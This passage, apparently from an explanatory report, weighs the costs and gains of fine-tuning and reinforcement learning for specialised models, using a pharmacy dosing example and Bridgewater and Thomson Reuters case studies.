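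With a one-line prompt, the model gets 60 percent right. A fuller prompt and retrieval from the hospital's handbook raise this to 76 percent, which leaves 48 wrong answers. The pharmacists then paste the correct handbook page into the prompt for each of the 48, and the model gets 16 of them right. The search software had found the wrong page for those 16, so fixing the search brings accuracy to 84 percent without any training.

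Retrieval doesn't always help this much. Lorica reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11 percent of C3 AI's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60 percent, but each response took about two minutes.

SFT on 50 demonstrations raises the accuracy of the pharmacy's model to 86 percent, and SFT on 100 raises it to 88. The two-point gain is only four more correct answers, which could be chance, so the pharmacy can't yet tell whether another 100 demonstrations would help. It samples eight answers to each question from the fine-tuned model to see what kinds of mistakes remain.

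| Eight answers to the same question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| All right | 164 |
| Some right (half of them, on average) | 24 |
| All wrong, with the same dose every time | 9 |
| All wrong, with different doses | 3 |

The model gives the right dose on 88 percent of single attempts, and at least once for 94 percent of the questions. Seven of the nine identical mistakes come from one local rule about rounding the dose of an antibiotic. A few demonstrations of the rule, or a line in the prompt, should fix them and raise accuracy to 91.5 percent.

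RL could help with the 24 mixed questions, but the pharmacy has a cheaper option. Its software can ask the model for eight answers to each question and use the most common dose. If that dose is right for 16 of the 24, accuracy rises to 93.5 percent. At 200 questions a day, the seven extra answers per question would cost about $225 a year at Tinker's price. The software could also warn the pharmacist whenever the eight answers disagree. RL might do better, but even if it made the model reliable on all 24, accuracy would reach only 97.5 percent.

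If the reward checks only the dose, GRPO could learn from only those 24 questions, 12 percent of the total. If the pharmacists labelled 1,000 new questions, about 120 would be useful at the start of training. Instead, the model could answer 8,300 old questions from the pharmacy's records eight times each, for about $29, and the software could discard every question with eight identical doses. That would leave about 1,100 for the pharmacists to label, and about 1,000 of those should have both right and wrong answers. A pharmacist should still check some of the discarded questions, because eight identical answers can all be wrong.

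Finally, two pharmacists independently mark the same 100 answers. They agree on the dose in 97 cases but on the quality of the explanation in only 70. OpenAI's guide makes agreement between expert graders a condition for RL, so the pharmacy could train on the dose but not yet on the explanation.

Lawyers have the same difficulty. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, cites a test in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.49. His team at Thomson Reuters treats a drop in agreement as a sign of unclear instructions rather than careless experts. The pharmacy should likewise rewrite its marking guide before giving it to a judge model.

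### Bridgewater

Su and colleagues at Bridgewater used a similar approach on six document-filtering tasks, such as deciding whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates. With simple prompts, Gemini, Claude and GPT models averaged about 50 percent accuracy.

Bridgewater's investors then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. In one prompt, the model had to label an article "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" or "irrelevant", rather than just say whether it was relevant. News of a small company's share offering, for example, is relevant but uninteresting. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2 percent. Automatic prompt optimisation did not raise accuracy further, and the investors wanted at least 80 percent.

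Bridgewater first bought training labels from vendors whose staff weren't investors. Many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. The team then tested a trained model on its own training examples. Where the model's answer differed from the label, either the example was difficult or the label was wrong, and the team sent only those examples to the investors. This saves a lot of expert time, but it probably misses mistakes that the vendors made consistently, since the model will have learned them.

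Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, using GRPO with three changes. One was to draw each batch from a single task, rotating through the six tasks. Another was to use a loss called CISPO, which limits the weight of tokens whose probability has changed a lot instead of ignoring them.

The last change lowered the reward when the model moved away from a teacher, an earlier version of itself. Every 20 steps, the current version became the new teacher if it had the best validation accuracy so far. Su and colleagues call this on-policy distillation, but it works more like a KL penalty with a changing reference model, because the penalty is one number for the whole answer.

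| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best commercial model, expert prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 73.5% |
| Full recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe without rotating batches | 72.2% |
| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6% |
| Full recipe without the teacher | 72.4% |
| Full recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

Plain GRPO did worse than a well-prompted commercial model, so a team that tried only the standard method would have concluded that training wasn't worthwhile. Removing any one of the three changes dropped accuracy to about that of plain GRPO, so the changes seem to work only in combination, although the results have no error margins.

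The finished model made 30 percent fewer mistakes than the best commercial model and cost 13.8 times less per task. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that these figures come from the companies' own evaluation. Su and colleagues don't report the number of labels or the project's cost, and they don't compare RL with SFT on the same labels. Their results therefore support training a model on expert judgement, but don't show that RL was necessary.

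Wrong labels were again the main obstacle when Bridgewater (2026) trained models to turn plain-language questions into database queries. After RL on corrected data, one of its models beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on a test that experts had checked. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that wrong reference answers did little harm in mathematics, so the pharmacy shouldn't assume that either result applies to drug doses.

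### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters greatly improved its legal assistant, CoCounsel, before it trained its own model. Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, told Bronsdon (2026) in *Thomson 1* that the old version could answer about 25 percent of an internal set of legal questions in one attempt. After the company rebuilt the software and the tools that the models use, the figure passed 70 percent.

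The company had also tried light training. According to Lorica, LoRA fine-tuning improved the tasks it targeted but made other abilities worse. Kardos-Nyheim cites 2024 research that found that instruction-following suffers most. That would be a serious loss for lawyers, whose documents have to follow a set format, a jurisdiction's rules and a client's preferences. Thomson Reuters also didn't want to depend on another company's prices and plans.

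The company therefore moved to deeper training. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how it started with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B and changed all the model's weights through continued pre-training, two rounds of DPO and then RL, testing for forgetting throughout. The final run cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, about 1 percent of the estimated total of about $40 million, which includes staff, experts and earlier experiments. Thomson Reuters (2026) gives the same total.

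| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Legal tasks | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Just over half of the average gain came from long documents and political neutrality, neither of which tests legal knowledge. On legal tasks, Thomson scored about five points higher than the original model, level with Claude Opus 4.8. Factuality fell by 2.5 points and robustness by 6.4, although Chen, Parker and colleagues describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting.

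The company also asked experts to compare answers in more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system wrote each answer. The experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson could search the company's licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems searched the web, so better sources may explain some of its advantage.

Thomson Reuters says the model's first use in CoCounsel is reviewing large collections of documents, where a lower price per document matters a great deal.

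### When does a specialised model pay for itself?

If a specialised model is cheaper to run than the commercial model it replaces, the number of queries needed to recover the cost is

break-even queries = project cost ÷ saving per query

A $20,000 project that saves $0.004 a query pays for itself after 5 million queries. At Bridgewater's cost ratio, the project would save that much by replacing a commercial model that costs about $0.0043 per document.

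This leaves out upkeep, which includes retesting the model, retraining it when the rules change and eventually moving to a newer base model. C3 AI has repeated its training over five generations of models, according to Lorica.

A newer general model may also become as good and as cheap. Suppose upkeep costs $500 a month and there is a 5 percent chance each month that this happens. The specialised model will then be useful for 20 months on average, so

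expected gain = 20 × (0.004 × queries per month − 500) − 20,000

| Queries per month | Monthly saving after upkeep | Time to recover $20,000 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | $0 | never | −$20,000 |
| 250,000 | $500 | 40 months | −$10,000 |
| 375,000 | $1,000 | 20 months | $0 |
| 1,000,000 | $3,500 | 6 months | $50,000 |

At 375,000 queries a month, the project breaks even on average but has only a little over a one-in-three chance of recovering its cost. A few models stay useful for much longer than the rest, which raises the average useful life to 20 months.

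The saving per query can also be far larger than $0.004. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), long legal tasks cost $0.92 each with a specialised DeepSeek model and $6.40 each with Claude Opus 5.5. At that difference, a $20,000 cost is recovered after about 3,650 tasks. Noeri sells this kind of specialisation, and part of the saving comes from using a cheaper base model.

Savings on queries hardly matter for the pharmacy, which would need 68 years to reach 5 million questions at 200 a day. Its case for RL depends on avoiding mistakes. If a pharmacist spends five minutes correcting each wrong dose, at $100 an hour, raising accuracy from 93.5 to 97.5 percent would avoid about 2,900 corrections a year, worth about $24,000. Finishing the RL project would cost about $22,000 more, based on the earlier bill. With upkeep of $500 a month, it would pay for itself in about 14 months.

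If RL achieved only half of that improvement, recovering the cost would take about three and a half years, and a better general model would probably arrive first. This calculation also assumes that the pharmacist catches every mistake. A wrong dose that reaches a patient could do far more harm than the loss of five minutes, which makes accuracy more valuable than estimated here.

### Dependence on suppliers

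An organisation that trains a model through an outside service also depends on that service continuing. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers have until 6 January 2027 to start new jobs, and OpenAI will run their models only until it retires the base models. Its RL service supports only o4-mini, which dates from April 2025, so a customer who started now would be specialising a model that is well out of date.

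Services that train open-weight models are the main alternative. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker own their data, and the company promises not to train on it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and RL for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Amazon offers Nova Forge in addition to its RL service, and Reddit used Nova Forge to train a moderation model.

A hospital that can't send patient data outside could use OpenRL, which runs on an organisation's own computers. According to *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026), Google released OpenRL as a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source infrastructure software. The hospital would still need GPUs and an engineer to run it.

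Before the pharmacy chooses a service, it should check that it can download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. It should also keep its test questions, demonstrations, rubrics and verifier in ordinary files and code, so that it can repeat the training on another service or a newer model without asking the pharmacists to redo their work.

### Should the organisation pay for RL?

The best argument for skipping RL is that cheaper steps often produce most of the improvement. At Bridgewater, better prompts raised the accuracy of commercial models by about 25 points, and the trained model scored only 6.5 points higher than the best of them. At Thomson Reuters, new tools nearly tripled CoCounsel's score on the company's internal questions. An organisation can also move its prompts, tools and document search to a better general model with little work, but it has to repeat any training.

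SFT may also leave little for RL to improve, as it did on the GPU faults. If ordinary SFT falls short, the same demonstrations can be used in other ways that are cheaper than RL. Thinking Machines Lab reports a test in which self-distillation with expert demonstrations raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at using tools from 42.9 to 70.6 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for ordinary SFT.

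RL makes most sense when experts can recognise a good answer but can't explain how to produce one. Bridgewater's investors found their six tasks easy but struggled to describe how they decided. Improving the prompts had stopped helping, and waiting for better general models didn't look promising either, because Su and colleagues found GPT-5.4 only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2, at a 43 percent higher price. General models may continue to lack this kind of judgement if nobody publishes it.

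More recent models haven't clearly closed the gap. In Noeri's November tests on finance and law, its specialised model scored 66.0 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4. But Noeri changed the data, the surrounding software and the model together, so the result doesn't show how much training contributed.

RL also has an advantage over SFT when experts supply only a final answer, such as "relevant" or a dose, because the model can still learn to reason before answering, as it did on the medical exam questions. A quick round of SFT on the same labels costs almost nothing extra, so it is worth testing that advantage before paying for a full RL run.
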